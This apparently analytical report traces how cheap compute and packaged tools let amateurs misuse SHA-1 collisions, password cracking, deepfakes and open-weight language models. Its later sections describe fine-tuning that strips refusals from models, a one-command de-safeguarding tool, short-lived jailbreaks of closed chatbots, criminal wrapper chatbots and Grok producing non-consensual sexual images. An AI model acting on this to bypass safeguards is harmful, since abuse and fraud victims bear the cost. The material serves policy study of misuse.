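The 2015 estimate came from researchers who had moved the work to graphics cards. *Collisions w/SHA-1 ~$100,000 TODAY* (Baker, 2015) quotes the announcement that criminal syndicates could now afford a collision, almost two years earlier than expected. The first collision, which Stevens and colleagues produced in 2017, cost more than the estimate. It took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-card time, spread over several data centres. The lower 2017 figure in the table is for an attacker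 who waits to rent spare capacity until it is cheap.

Schneier (2017), in *SHA-1 Collision Found*, called the 2012 estimate "pretty accurate", but this was partly luck, because its errors nearly cancelled out. The speeds that Stevens and colleagues measured imply about 220 cycles per hash, not 16,384, which by itself made Walker's cost some 70 times too high. But the real attack took nearly nine times as many hash computations as Walker assumed, and a reader of Schneier's blog objected that Amazon's $350 server was about ten times less powerful than the calculation assumed.

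By 2020 the forecast cost of a SHA-1 collision was about six times too high, mainly because the method of attack had improved. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin cut the work needed on the same graphics card from the equivalent of 2⁶⁴·⁷ hash computations to 2⁶¹·², an 11-fold saving in three years. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, a sixfold error means the attack became affordable about four years earlier than forecast.

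Leurent and Peyrin also carried out a more useful and more difficult attack, the chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two documents begins. They made two encryption keys in different people's names, so that a signature vouching for one also vouched for the other. This took two months on 900 rented gaming cards and cost $75,000, though they estimated it could be done for $45,000. Walker's similar figure of $43,000 for 2021 was for the easier attack, so the two figures aren't comparable.

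### How long SHA-1 took to retire

In 2006, a year after Wang's attack, NIST told US federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest. It repeated the advice in 2012 and 2015 (NIST, 2022). Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates agreed in 2014 to phase out SHA-1. The next year some of them proposed extending the deadline for issuing SHA-1 certificates, but they withdrew the proposal almost as soon as the researchers published their $75,000 to $120,000 estimate. A credible cost forecast can therefore change behaviour before anyone carries out the attack.

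Other users abandoned SHA-1 more slowly. Around the end of 2019, about 17% of servers offering SSH, a protocol for remote login, still used it to sign the start of a connection. NIST plans to finish withdrawing SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first serious attack and 13 years after the first actual collision.

An ordinary SHA-1 collision probably became affordable for amateurs between 2021 and 2023, if its cost kept halving every 18 months from $11,000. Web browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates by then, but much other software still accepted them.

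### Graphics cards and leaked passwords

Free programs for guessing passwords had existed since the early 1990s. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers use its graphics cards for general calculations, and later that year the Russian company ElcomSoft announced password-recovery software that ran on them. Free programs that used graphics cards, such as hashcat, followed within a few years. Graphics cards suit the job because each guess is independent of the others and a card can work on thousands at once. The GTX 970 in the earlier example computes SHA-1 about 36 times as fast as all ten cores of the server processor combined.

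Leaked passwords made an even bigger difference. In December 2009 an intruder stole about 32 million passwords from RockYou, a maker of applications for social networks, which had stored them without hashing. The list soon circulated freely. Without duplicates it holds about 14 million passwords, so an attacker who tries only these reduces *N* from 6.6 × 10¹⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁷, a factor of over 400 million. A single processor core can hash the whole list in under two seconds. For passwords that are not on the list, cracking programs generate guesses from the patterns found in it, such as a name followed by a year.

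When amateurs can afford to crack a password depends on the password. They have been able to crack common ones for as long as home computers have been able to run the software. For random passwords, the date depends on their length and on the hash function. If guessing speed per dollar doubles every 18 months, one more character delays that date by about ten years.

### Cheaper ways in

Many people use the same password on several websites. An attacker who has a list of addresses and passwords from one site can try them on another, which takes almost no compute. In July 2012 the file-storage company Dropbox reported that intruders had used passwords stolen from other sites to get into some users' accounts and an employee's. Blaze and colleagues had warned in 1996 that brute force was the worst case for the attacker, since it was easier to get around encryption than to try every key.

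Hash collisions show that cheap compute may matter little on its own. MD5, an older hash function, is so weak that, according to Stevens and colleagues, a decent smartphone can find a collision, meaning two files with the same hash. In 2008 researchers used 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge the credentials of an authority that vouches for websites. But the best-known malicious use was in Flame, espionage software linked to governments and discovered in the Middle East in 2012, which used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Windows update. To exploit a collision, an attacker must get a trusted party to sign one of the two files, which takes skill and a suitable target. In *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, Gutmann (2020) objected to Leurent and Peyrin's claim that SHA-1 signatures now offered virtually no security, since the attack worked only for someone who had two months and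 tens of thousands of dollars.

The lack of known amateur cases is better evidence that amateurs haven't used collision attacks than that they haven't broken ciphers. Someone who secretly decrypts a message leaves no trace, so nobody can tell how often amateurs have broken DES. But investigators can detect a collision attack from a single file, as they did with Flame.

### Making the barrier rise with the hardware

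DES had a fixed 56-bit key, just as a law can set a fixed compute threshold. Bcrypt, a password-hashing method that Niels Provos and David Mazières published in 1999, lets a website adjust how long each guess takes. The website chooses a number *c*, and bcrypt repeats its main step 2ᶜ times, so raising *c* by one doubles the time per guess. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 months and the site raises *c* by one each time, the attacker's guessing rate stays the same. The time the site needs to check a login also stays the same if its servers speed up equally.

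Suppose a site sets *c* so that an attacker's graphics card manages 1,000 guesses a second. A random eight-character password would then take about 105,000 years to find, compared with ten days for SHA-1 on the GTX 970. But the card could still try the whole RockYou list in four hours. Bcrypt also mixes a different random value, called a salt, into each password before hashing it, so the attacker must repeat the four-hour search for every user and cannot prepare tables in advance.

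The site has to do the same work at every login, which limits how high it can set *c*. It also can't recompute a user's hash at the new setting without the password, so it normally has to wait until that user next logs in. The hashes of abandoned accounts therefore usually stay at the old setting and get cheaper to attack each year.

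## Deepfake images, video and voices

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something they never did. The main harm so far comes from people making sexual images of others without their consent. Deepfakes had no deliberate compute barrier like the one built into ciphers, and a gaming computer was enough to make them from early on. Amateurs first lacked a method, then a usable tool, and later a trained model that only a company could afford to build.

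### Face-swapped video

Film studios were putting actors' faces onto stunt doubles by the early 1990s, at great expense. March 2016 is a better starting date for deepfakes, because that is when university researchers in Germany and the United States showed Face2Face, a program that made people in ordinary online videos copy an actor's expressions in real time. Histories usually begin in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones, but the first of these made small, blurry images and did not swap faces in video.

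In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting sexual videos with the faces of famous actresses, made on a home computer. The user could program, unlike most people who wanted to do the same. In January 2018 someone released FakeApp, which let people use the method by clicking a few buttons. As with Firesheep, people already had the hardware, and the tool removed the need for skill. The first documented harm came slightly before the packaged tool, although a strict definition of an amateur might exclude the programmer responsible.

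The Dutch company Deeptrace, which sold detection software, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. According to Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), 96% were pornographic, and the four largest sites dedicated to them had received 134 million views. The oldest of these sites dated from February 2018. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reported that all the people in the pornographic videos were women and that most of the tools needed about 250 images of the target. This made people who were often on camera easier to target, and Quartz noted that actresses and South Korean pop musicians were common victims. People could also buy deepfakes instead of making them, and some sellers charged as little as $3 a video, according to Tech Times (2019).

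Mid-2019 is a reasonable date for wide use based on the size of the audience, but it is too early based on the number of victims.

### From many photographs to one

DeepNude, a program released in June 2019, turned a single photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Users no longer had to collect images of their target, so anyone with one picture online could become a victim. Its creator withdrew it within days, but copies survived. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a campaign group that found versions on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2023.

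Kamachee and colleagues describe the tools available before 2022 as slow, inflexible or inconsistently realistic. The next generation of models were trained on enormous collections of captioned pictures and could produce a realistic image from a typed description. Users no longer needed a suitable picture to alter or any knowledge of image editing.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Two companies released such models within about four months of each other, one with tight restrictions and one with almost none. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept it on its own servers. It removed explicit pictures from the training data, blocked requests for sexual content or named celebrities, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at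 scale to make sexual images of particular people.

In early August 2022 the start-up Stability AI gave its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). On 22 August it published the weights. A week later, Willison pointed out in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could now run the model at home. The model came with a filter for sexual content, which users could simply switch off, and its training data had included a substantial amount of pornography.

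Software for personalising the model followed almost at once. In September 2022 researchers published a way to train it to reproduce a particular face from three to five photographs. Hobbyists then trained versions on pornography and wrote simple interfaces, and others built websites that did all the processing for the customer. By September 2023, 34 providers of synthetic sexual imagery were attracting over 24 million unique visitors a month, according to figures from the research company Graphika quoted by Kamachee and colleagues. Not all visitors use the services, so this figure may overstate the harm. Reports to the US national hotline of child sexual exploitation involving generative AI also rose, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, though some concerned other uses, such as written advice on grooming.

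Keeping DALL-E 2's weights private therefore delayed misuse by about four months, until a competitor made a similar ability available to everyone. Even four months may overstate the effect, especially for sexual images. OpenAI had trained the model on data without explicit pictures, so if it had published the weights in April, abusers would have had to train the model on such pictures themselves. For sexual images, filtering the data may have gained more time than keeping the weights private. If OpenAI had done neither, the harm could have started four months earlier.

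Stability AI later ran something close to a test of filtering. In November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on data from which it had removed adult content. After users complained, it apparently included such content again in its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched a large model-sharing site for sexual images made with each generation and for modified models with sexual tags.

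| Model | Sexual images found | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per non-sexual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | over 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | over 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The filtered model was also unpopular for other reasons, which explains part of the difference in the raw counts. The ratio in the last column largely corrects for this, and the filtered model's ratio is still less than half that of either other model. Filtering clearly made the model less useful for sexual images. It is much less likely to have reduced the total number of these images, because anyone who wanted to make them could keep using the version released in August.

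### Cloned voices

In November 2016 the software company Adobe demonstrated a prototype that could generate new words in a person's voice after analysing about 20 minutes of their speech, but never put it on sale. In 2018 Google researchers described a method that needed only a few seconds of speech, and in 2019 a student at the University of Liège published free software based on it. From then on, an amateur with a graphics card could afford to clone a voice, but installing the software took some skill and the results were rough.

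In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a website where users could upload a short recording of a voice, type some text and hear it read in that voice. Within days people were posting clips of celebrities' cloned voices reading racist and violent passages. ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse and restricted cloning to paying customers. The first well-documented harm by amateurs using voice cloning came in the same month as the packaged tool, about four years after the compute became affordable.

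The table sets out the dates for all three. For sexual images it starts the clock with DALL-E 2.

| | Face-swapped video | Generated sexual images | Cloned voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | March 2016 | April 2022 | November 2016 |
| Affordable to an amateur | Late 2017 | August 2022 | 2019 |
| Packaged tool | January 2018 | Late 2022 | January 2023 |
| First documented harm by amateurs | Late 2017 | Late 2022 or early 2023 | January 2023 |
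| Wide use | Mid-2019 | September 2023 to 2024 | Unknown |
| Affordability lag | Under two years | Four months | Two to three years |
| Uptake lag | Under two years | One to two years | Unknown |

The column for sexual images depends most on the choice of starting point. If DeepNude counts as the same capability, the affordable date and the date of the packaged tool would both be June 2019, and the uptake lag would be four or five years. The later date seems better because DeepNude did only one thing and was unreliable. Either way, these lags are shorter than those for file sharing or DES. The affordability lag for images was especially short because a company paid for the training and gave the model away.

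### How common sexual deepfakes are

The most recent counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed. Its analysts assess each image against the legal definition. In the first half of 2026, they identified 6,310 realistic AI-generated images, 40% more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

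That figure leaves out video, which had grown much faster the year before. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, only 14% more than in 2024. But the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to 4,586. Offenders may have moved to video as the models improved, or analysts may have come across fewer large collections of stills. The counts cover only what one hotline found, so they are a minimum and a poor guide to the rate of growth. AI-generated stills made up 1% of all the abuse images the charity acted on in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

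Children in the UK can also report sexual images of themselves through a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that AI did not produce all of them.

For adults, the best measurements concern Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok made an image in about 50,000 of them. Using an AI model and human annotators, the researchers estimated that about 3% of these image conversations produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. About four-fifths of the targets appeared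 to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

By then X had already tightened its rules. The surge came after 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk, who owns the company, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. Two groups estimated how many were sexual:

- The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the total at 1.8 million or more, at least 41% of the posts.
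- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexual, which implies about three million. Its count included men and children, and anyone in swimwear or underwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, or about 23,000 when scaled up.

Neither group checked whether the person in each picture had consented, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the later 3%. Some of the images may have shown people who asked for them, or people who do not exist. The scale is still large. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

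Grok's weights were not public, so open release cannot explain the episode. Fontana and colleagues note that making and publishing a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining pictures of the victim, generating the image in private, and publishing it. On X, a one-line reply to someone's photograph did all four. A closed model with weak safeguards can therefore spread a harm faster than an open one, because users don't have to install anything and it comes with an audience. But its owner can also change it. X limited image-making on the site to paying users on 8 January and the following week barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, but its separate app and website still made sexual images in private.

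Nobody can make such a change to models that people have already downloaded. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 models that users of one sharing site had tagged as depicting a celebrity. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Most were small add-ons to an open-weight image model, and some took only 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a good home computer to make. Of about 2,100 deepfake models examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Some of the "celebrities" were minor Instagram users, one with fewer than 10,000 followers.

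These downloads do not measure abuse directly. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% carried an explicit one, although the site's ban on sexual images of real people gave makers a reason to hide their purpose. Only about 2,800 users had uploaded all the models, and one of them had uploaded 975. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found a similar bias in paid requests for deepfakes on a model-sharing site, where 289 of 321 requests targeted women.

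Surveys come closest to counting victims. A survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, published by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues in 2024, found that 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share it, or to similar behaviour. Respondents may not know that a fake of them exists, or may wrongly suspect one. Hawkins and colleagues quote higher figures for teenagers. In the United States, 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and in the UK, 13% of teenagers had some experience of such images. These figures measure exposure rather than the number of victims, and one incident can lead hundreds of students at a school to answer yes.

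### Fraud and elections

In 2019 Henry Ajder, Deeptrace's head of research, complained to Tech Times that "the debate is all about the politics or fraud," although the count showed that nearly all the videos were pornographic. Fortune (2019) noted emerging evidence of scams and political plots, but far fewer videos depicted politicians or business leaders.

Some of the frauds since then have been large. In March 2019 a caller who sounded like the head of a German parent company persuaded the chief executive of a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. The firm's insurer blamed voice-cloning software, but nobody published a recording, and a good mimic could have done the same. The evidence is stronger for a case in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. These cases show that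 the method works, but not how common it is. Few victims record the call, and those who lose money can rarely prove that the voice was artificial, so the table gives no date for the wide use of cloned voices.

Election deepfakes have done less harm than people forecast. In the best-known American example, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in January 2024 in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had commissioned it from an amateur, a street magician. Biden won the primary anyway. After the many national elections of 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had rated. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, but a wave of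 effective political deepfakes would probably have been noticed.

The likely reason is that political deception has easier alternatives to deepfakes. A misleading caption or an old clip can work as well as a synthetic video, and a candidate can publicly deny a fake. A sexual deepfake, by contrast, humiliates its victim even when everyone who sees it knows it is false. Forecasters who looked only at the technology's capabilities could not tell these cases apart.

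### The legal response

California banned some political and pornographic deepfakes in October 2019, about two years after the first Reddit videos. China restricted falsified media the same year, according to *Deepfakes Go Mainstream*. By 2023, 48 US states had laws against sharing intimate images without consent, though not all covered synthetic images. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes but not making them. The government has since made it illegal to adapt an AI model to produce child sexual abuse material.

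President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, the first US federal law aimed at the problem, on 19 May 2025. This was seven and a half years after the first face-swapped videos appeared on Reddit and nearly three years after Stable Diffusion's release. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether they are real or synthetic. Since May 2026, it has also required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement may matter a good deal, because Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which X went three weeks without removing any of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity, but quickly removed those they reported as copyright violations.

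MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House vote, when a service provider cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used the volume of ordinary pornography on each of three other forums to predict how many sexual deepfakes people would have posted there without the vote or the closure. Posts and requests exceeded the prediction on all three forums, although on one the increase began before the vote.

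This is good evidence that users moved elsewhere, but total activity may still have fallen, because the comparison does not count the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed. The data also end in September 2025, eight months before websites had to comply with the removal rule. Users of model-sharing sites moved in the same way. One large site banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from new laws and payment companies. Users soon archived more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to another site, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

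## Open-weight language models adapted for crime and abuse

Language models write text and code, so the harms to look for are scams, malware, harassment and abusive role play. As with Stable Diffusion, companies paid for the training and amateurs adapted the models. But offenders could also get much of what they wanted from commercial chatbots, so it is harder to tell how much difference open weights made.

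### From GPT-4chan to WormGPT

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, a small open-weight model that volunteers had published a year earlier, on more than 100 million posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan. He then used it to post about 30,000 messages there, many of them racist. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, soon blocked downloads, but people already had copies. Kilcher was not an amateur, but the episode showed that adapting a model for abuse took little money.

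Better models followed in 2023. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, which it offered only to researchers who applied for access. Training the largest version had taken about three weeks on 2,048 specialised chips. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on 4chan as a BitTorrent download. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted it.

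The original LLaMA continued whatever text it received and had not been trained to follow instructions. In March, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA to do so and called the result Alpaca, an early example of cheap distillation. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 sample answers from one of its closed models and spent less than $100 on fine-tuning. In their own blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as those of the OpenAI model. This result overstated Alpaca's ability, since later research found that such imitations copy a model's style better than its knowledge. Stanford took its public demonstration offline within about a week, partly because of safety concerns, but hobbyists had already reproduced the method on home graphics cards.

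By May 2023 hobbyists were publishing versions of open-weight models that no longer refused requests. That summer a seller on a hacking forum advertised subscriptions to WormGPT, an unrestricted chatbot. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites press coverage of WormGPT from 17 July onward. The seller closed the service in August, shortly after Krebs published a profile of the person behind it.

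### How many modified models there are

Fine-tuning can usually remove a model's refusals at little cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in mid-2026, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible with access to the weights".

Modified copies now appear within days of a model's release. In September 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller and cheaper member of its GLM family. According to a post on the blog jyn.dev, a version without refusals was online within about a week, and the hardware to run it cost $5,000 to $15,000. That is somewhat above an amateur's budget, though renting is cheaper. Many modified models are much smaller and run on a laptop.

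Three counts give an idea of the total. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from about 1,200 models known to lack safeguards and found others through the links between models and training data on Hugging Face. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched the same site by keyword and had an AI model classify the results. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure based on the tags uploaders chose.

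| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Models from which someone deliberately removed safeguards | 3,471, plus 8,164 compressed copies |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as having had safeguards removed | Over 6,500 |

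These figures don't form a trend, because each uses a different definition. Nobody checked the AI model's classifications for 10a Labs by hand. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of their models and confirmed that all lacked safeguards, but their definition is very broad, which matters most for the download counts. They report that 25 of the models had over a million downloads each. The one with over 19 million is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary model that its developer released without safeguards. Most people who downloaded it probably wanted a good free model.

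The rate of production is more informative because 10a Labs measured it the same way throughout. People published about 89 new modified models a month until November 2025, when a free program let users modify a model with a single command. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of people who had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

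This packaged tool affected the supply of modified models more than their use. 10a Labs counted new applications on GitHub built on modified models and found that they rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before the tool came out and coincided with improvements to Ollama, an ordinary program for running models at home, which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions. Once one person has removed a model's safeguards, everyone else needs an easy way to run the modified version.

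Compressed copies also make removal difficult. Three accounts made 52% of them, so acting against a few accounts could in principle affect much of the supply. One of those accounts, which had published 936 copies, is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says other copies of the models remain available. The site's rules ban models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but do not necessarily cover models without refusals. In early October 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face removed a modified GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up similar models, including some from the same uploader.

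Counts of modified models may soon matter less, because some new models barely refuse harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test.

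### What people build with them

None of these numbers measures harm. 10a Labs classed 411 (25%) of the 1,643 GitHub applications it found as explicitly malicious. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. Another 16% were security tools, which defenders can use as well as attackers, and only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. Few of the applications seem to have had much of an audience. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or roughly seven each.

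Sexual role play has a clearer market. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites running on models without safeguards. Many of the sites offered erotic conversation, and some of the content involved children. One site, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. A search of three underground forums turned up only 32 listings related to models without safeguards.

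### What offenders use

The best evidence on small-time offenders comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026). Hughes, Collier and Thomas used a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 closely, and later added data up to 10 July 2026.

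Most offenders who used AI used mainstream closed services, mainly for spam websites, social media bots, romance scams and routine programming. Beginners benefited little because they could not spot mistakes in the code and already had scripts to copy. Interest in unrestricted criminal chatbots was high, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a closed model's safeguards, rarely worked for more than a week. Some turned to open-weight models on their own machines, but these were slower and generally much worse.

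This is fairly strong evidence about open forums, where members would gain status by showing off a method that worked. It is weak evidence about professional gangs, which do not discuss their work there. The data also end only weeks after the release of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that, within about a week of the release, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how to use the model for hacking. One analyst expected it to replace the criminal chatbots and stolen accounts that hackers had been buying. Another said that much of the AI-written malware in circulation was still poor, and that few offenders had the skill to use AI at scale.

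AI companies see more serious offenders, but only among their own users. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described one criminal who had used its coding tool Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Another sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written it without Claude. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that the networks mostly used AI to speed up old methods. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly described state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia using Google's Gemini for research, coding and deceptive emails.

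Many offenders buy access to closed models through someone else, or steal it. In early 2025 Microsoft named members of a network that had broken into customers' accounts on its AI service and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities. By May 2026, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, criminals were using specialised software and automated sign-ups to get anonymous premium accounts in bulk. The group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims left with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and underground markets for stolen logins. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in 2026 in fraudulent sellers, who offered access to Claude that they did not have.

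These sources probably understate the use of open weights, since someone who runs a model at home appears in no company's records. Few cases are known. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware, which it linked to a Russian state group, that got its commands from an open-weight Chinese model. The malware reached the model through a hosted service, which made it easier to trace. A month later the security company ESET reported the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran on an open-weight model from OpenAI, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Sometimes nobody can identify the model. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Google was confident that AI had helped them find and exploit the flaw, because their script contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity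 score. It could say only that the model was probably not Gemini.

Up to mid-2026, the offenders researchers could observe mostly preferred closed models, mainly for their quality. That reason is getting weaker, since AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months.

### Whether criminal models were thin wrappers

Security researchers often dismiss products like WormGPT as thin wrappers, meaning someone else's model with a new name and a few added instructions. The evidence largely supports them:

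- WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan. The developers of a criminal chatbot that Hughes and colleagues do not name also admitted to using GPT-J, and said that anyone could do as well or better with a jailbroken ChatGPT.
- *Malla* (2024), a study of 212 malicious AI services, traced DarkGPT to an OpenAI model and FreedomGPT to a modified Llama 2. The OpenAI models were better than the open-weight ones at writing malicious code and phishing emails.
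- In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two new products sold under the WormGPT name. One ran on xAI's closed model Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model.
- Xanthorox's sellers claimed to have their own model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on jailbroken commercial services.

None of these sellers had trained a model from scratch. But a company can shut down only the wrappers that depend on its own service.

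A thin wrapper can still be a useful packaged tool, as Firesheep was. The market for these tools has lasted. Google Threat Intelligence Group described it as having matured in 2025, with several products that combined phishing, malware and the search for software flaws. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a seller on a hacking forum was offering an "uncensored" service called Luciferus by subscription in September 2026. Advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but they don't show whether the products work as promised.

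### The five dates

The table tracks one fixed capability, writing usable text or simple code from a plain-language request. In January 2022, OpenAI made available models that could do this. By then, anyone in a supported country could sign up and pay a few cents a page, so the first two dates are the same for closed services.

| | Closed services | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | January 2022 | January 2022 |
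| Affordable to an amateur | January 2022 | March 2023 |
| Packaged tool | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | Mid-2023 |
| First documented harm by amateurs | April 2023 | By October 2024 |
| Wide use | Unknown | Unknown |
| Affordability lag | None | 14 months |
| Uptake lag | Unknown | Unknown, but over three years for computer crime |

The interval would be under four months instead of 14 if measured from November 2022, when OpenAI released the model that Alpaca imitated.

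The date of first harm depends on what counts as harm. In April 2023 a man in Gansu, China, used ChatGPT to write false reports of a fatal train crash, and the police detained him. For computer crime, a better date is 2024, when three Japanese teenagers used ChatGPT to improve a program that broke into mobile phone accounts with leaked passwords. They opened new phone contracts in the victims' names and sold them. For open-weight models, the date is October 2024, when it became public that a data breach at Muah.AI had exposed users' requests, some of which described the sexual abuse of children.

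The long uptake lag for computer crime is not a reliable guide to open-weight models in general. The models of 2023 could write a scam email but were little help in breaking into a network, and offenders had closed models that did the same things better. Serious hacking ability came later, so any lag in its use should be counted from a later date. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

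### Building a delay into the weights

Because refusals are so easy to remove, some researchers have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. One method published in 2024 seemed to resist thousands of steps of further training, but later that year another team showed that small changes to the attack could defeat it.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics and about as well as the others on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts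 of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

However, the largest attack they tested would cost only tens of dollars on rented chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so that attack used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Filtering instead leaves an attacker short of the right text and the expertise to choose it, so it could delay a novice much longer than a trained biologist. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so connecting one to a search engine would remove much of the protection.

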